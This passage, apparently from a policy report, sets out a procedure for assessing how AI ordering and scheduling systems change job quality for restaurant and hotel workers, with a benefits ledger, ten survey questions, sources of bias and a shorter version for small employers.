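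4. Choose the comparison case. For stayers, the best one is often a branch of the same chain that has not yet installed the system. For leavers, it is the old job, compared with whatever they are doing now. Some would have left anyway. Jobs for the Future found that 15% of employees in low-quality jobs in 2025 were with a different employer a year later, or three people in a restaurant of 20. If four leave in the year after the system arrives, the assessor should not attribute all four departures to AI.

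5. Report the ledger with ranges. For the server's move to the shop, it would look like this.

| Loss per year in the shop job | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and tips | $4,500 | $4,500 | Payroll and card records, plus estimated cash tips |
| Staff meals | $1,000 | $1,500 | What the server would pay; shop price |
| Shift swaps | $0 | $2,670 | Server never swaps; published survey value |
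| Total | $5,500 | $8,670 | |
| Company, routine, references | not priced | not priced | Workers' own accounts |

6. Repeat after six and twelve months. The six-month survey can find people who are still out of work, and the twelve-month survey shows what their new jobs provide. The later survey also falls in the same season as the baseline. Tips at a beach restaurant in January say little about what a system installed in July has done.

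Employers and workers should agree at the start what will happen if the results are bad. For example, the restaurant could promise to raise base pay if tips fall by more than a tenth. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto argue in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* that including workers' views in the design of technology achieves little if workers have no assurance of benefiting. Their paper draws on interviews with 21 experts, not on a test of assessments, but the concern applies to any survey whose results the employer is free to ignore.

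### Ten questions, and one for leavers

An assessor can get wages, hours and paid leave from the employer's records but has to ask workers about the rest. Where the American Job Quality Study has a suitable question, the assessor should use its wording so that the answers can be compared with national data.

| Question | Existing survey or statistic that has it or could carry it |
|---|---|
| 1. How much did you take home in tips in the past two weeks, including cash and after sharing? | Tax form W-2, which has annual reported tips |
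| 2. What did you get free or at a discount through work in those two weeks? | The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages includes meals and lodging in most states; a new Current Population Survey supplement could cover the rest |
| 3. What would you have done without it? | The same supplement |
| 4. How do you get health insurance? | American Job Quality Study |
| 5. How far in advance do you usually know your days and hours? | American Job Quality Study |
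| 6. How many times in the past month did you swap a shift or take time off at short notice? | American Job Quality Study, which has a related question on input into time off |
| 7. Do you agree that you are treated with respect in this job? | American Job Quality Study |
| 8. Has this job injured you or made you ill in the past 12 months? | American Job Quality Study |
| 9. Who, outside your family, could tell you about another job or recommend you? | The Current Population Survey's supplement on displaced workers could carry it |
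| 10. How satisfied are you with your life as a whole, from 0 to 10? | American Job Quality Study |
| For leavers: What are you doing now, and did you choose to leave? | The supplement on displaced workers |

Questions 2 and 3 are the hardest to place because they concern the gaps in federal data. In a March letter, senators proposed a Current Population Survey supplement on AI and new questions in the government's survey of job openings and turnover about the occupations and wages of people who leave their employers (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Those questions could also cover the tips and insurance people had before leaving. Another possible place for questions 2 and 3 is the household survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, which already covers job quality and found that one in four workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous month.

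### How the results can mislead

A survey of only current staff can miss most of the losses. Suppose a restaurant with ten servers installs AI ordering. Eight stay and lose $3,000 a year each in tips, as in version A. The other two lose their jobs and up to $13,585 each in the first year, as in version B. The ten lose up to $51,170 in total that year, more than half of it from the two job losses. A survey of the remaining staff would find an average loss of $3,000, but the average for all ten could be as high as $5,117.

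Surveying only people who use AI, as Anthropic did with Claude users, can overstate the share of workers in quality jobs. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that AI users are more likely to hold quality jobs already. If a hotel has 20 office workers who use AI every week and 80 cleaners and cooks who never do, the national rates for the two groups (52% and 32% in quality jobs) would put 36% of the whole staff in quality jobs. A survey of only the AI users would find 52%.

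An employer that fills in the ledger on its own will tend to value benefits at what they cost to provide. The server's meals then come to $750 a year and the shift swaps to nothing, compared with as much as $4,170 in the ledger. The assessor should therefore get the quantities from the employer and the values from workers, and keep each worker's values from the employer, which could use them to estimate the lowest wage that worker would accept. Partnership on AI lists systems that make this kind of prediction as a risk.

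Recording an informal benefit can end it. A bakery's head office may not know that a branch manager lets staff take unsold bread, and may forbid it after reading about it in the assessment. Owners may also worry about tax. Recording a benefit does not change whether it is taxable, but it can draw attention to unpaid tax, so the employer should ask an accountant before the assessment starts. The assessor can report totals for the whole company without naming branches or managers, and ask the employer to promise not to withdraw any benefit because of the assessment. If workers still think they could lose a benefit by naming it, the assessor should leave it out of the written record and say that the list is incomplete.

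A single score can hide losses and who bears them. The American Job Quality Study gives a job a score of 1 (high), 2 or 3 (low) on each of five dimensions and averages them. A job with an average below 1.67 counts as a quality job, unless it scores low on financial well-being. Suppose software makes a cook's schedule unpredictable, which moves the schedule score from 1 to 3, while a new training program moves the growth score from 3 to 1. The average is unchanged, although a cook with small children may be much worse off. An average is acceptable in a national benchmark, but an assessment of one workplace should show each dimension separately for each role, and for workers who left as well as those who stayed.

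### A shorter version for small employers

The full procedure is expensive for a small business. Suppose a restaurant has 20 workers. Six of them spend an hour listing benefits, and all 20 spend 20 minutes on each of three surveys. At $20 an hour, that costs $520 in staff time. An outside assessor who works 30 hours at $60 an hour adds $1,800, for a total of $2,320, or $116 per worker. If the AI system saves the restaurant $12,000 a year, the assessment costs about a fifth of the first year's saving.

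In a family restaurant with five workers, the assessor might still need 20 hours. The cost would then be about $1,400, or $280 per worker, which could exceed what a simple AI phone host saves in several months. Requiring it for every purchase would be unreasonable. A shorter version is enough for most small employers, and only when a system affects ordering, tipping, schedules, monitoring or the number of jobs:

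- Before the system arrives, staff meet for half an hour and write one page on what they get from the job besides the wage, and what they dislike about it.
- The owner saves four weeks of rotas, card tips and sales, and notes roughly how much staff get in cash tips.
- The owner keeps a phone number for anyone who leaves, with their permission.
- Six months later, the owner compares tips as a share of sales, and late changes to the rota, with the earlier records.
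- Someone the staff trust asks each worker, and anyone who has left, what has improved and what they have lost.

For five workers, this takes a little over three hours of paid staff time, or about $70, and perhaps three hours of the owner's time. Measuring tips as a share of sales reduces seasonal effects but doesn't remove them. The short version doesn't estimate the dollar value of meals or company, and it can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. It should still reveal changes that justify a closer look, such as a fall in tips from 20% of sales to 15%, or a cook whose hours no longer fit around childcare.

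Who asks the questions matters more in a small workplace, because five people can't answer anonymously and may depend on the owner for favors as well as pay. A former employee or a local worker organization could call the workers. Partnership on AI wants developers as well as employers to carry out assessments. A company that sells ordering software to 500 restaurants, for example, could build a before-and-after report on tips for all of them.
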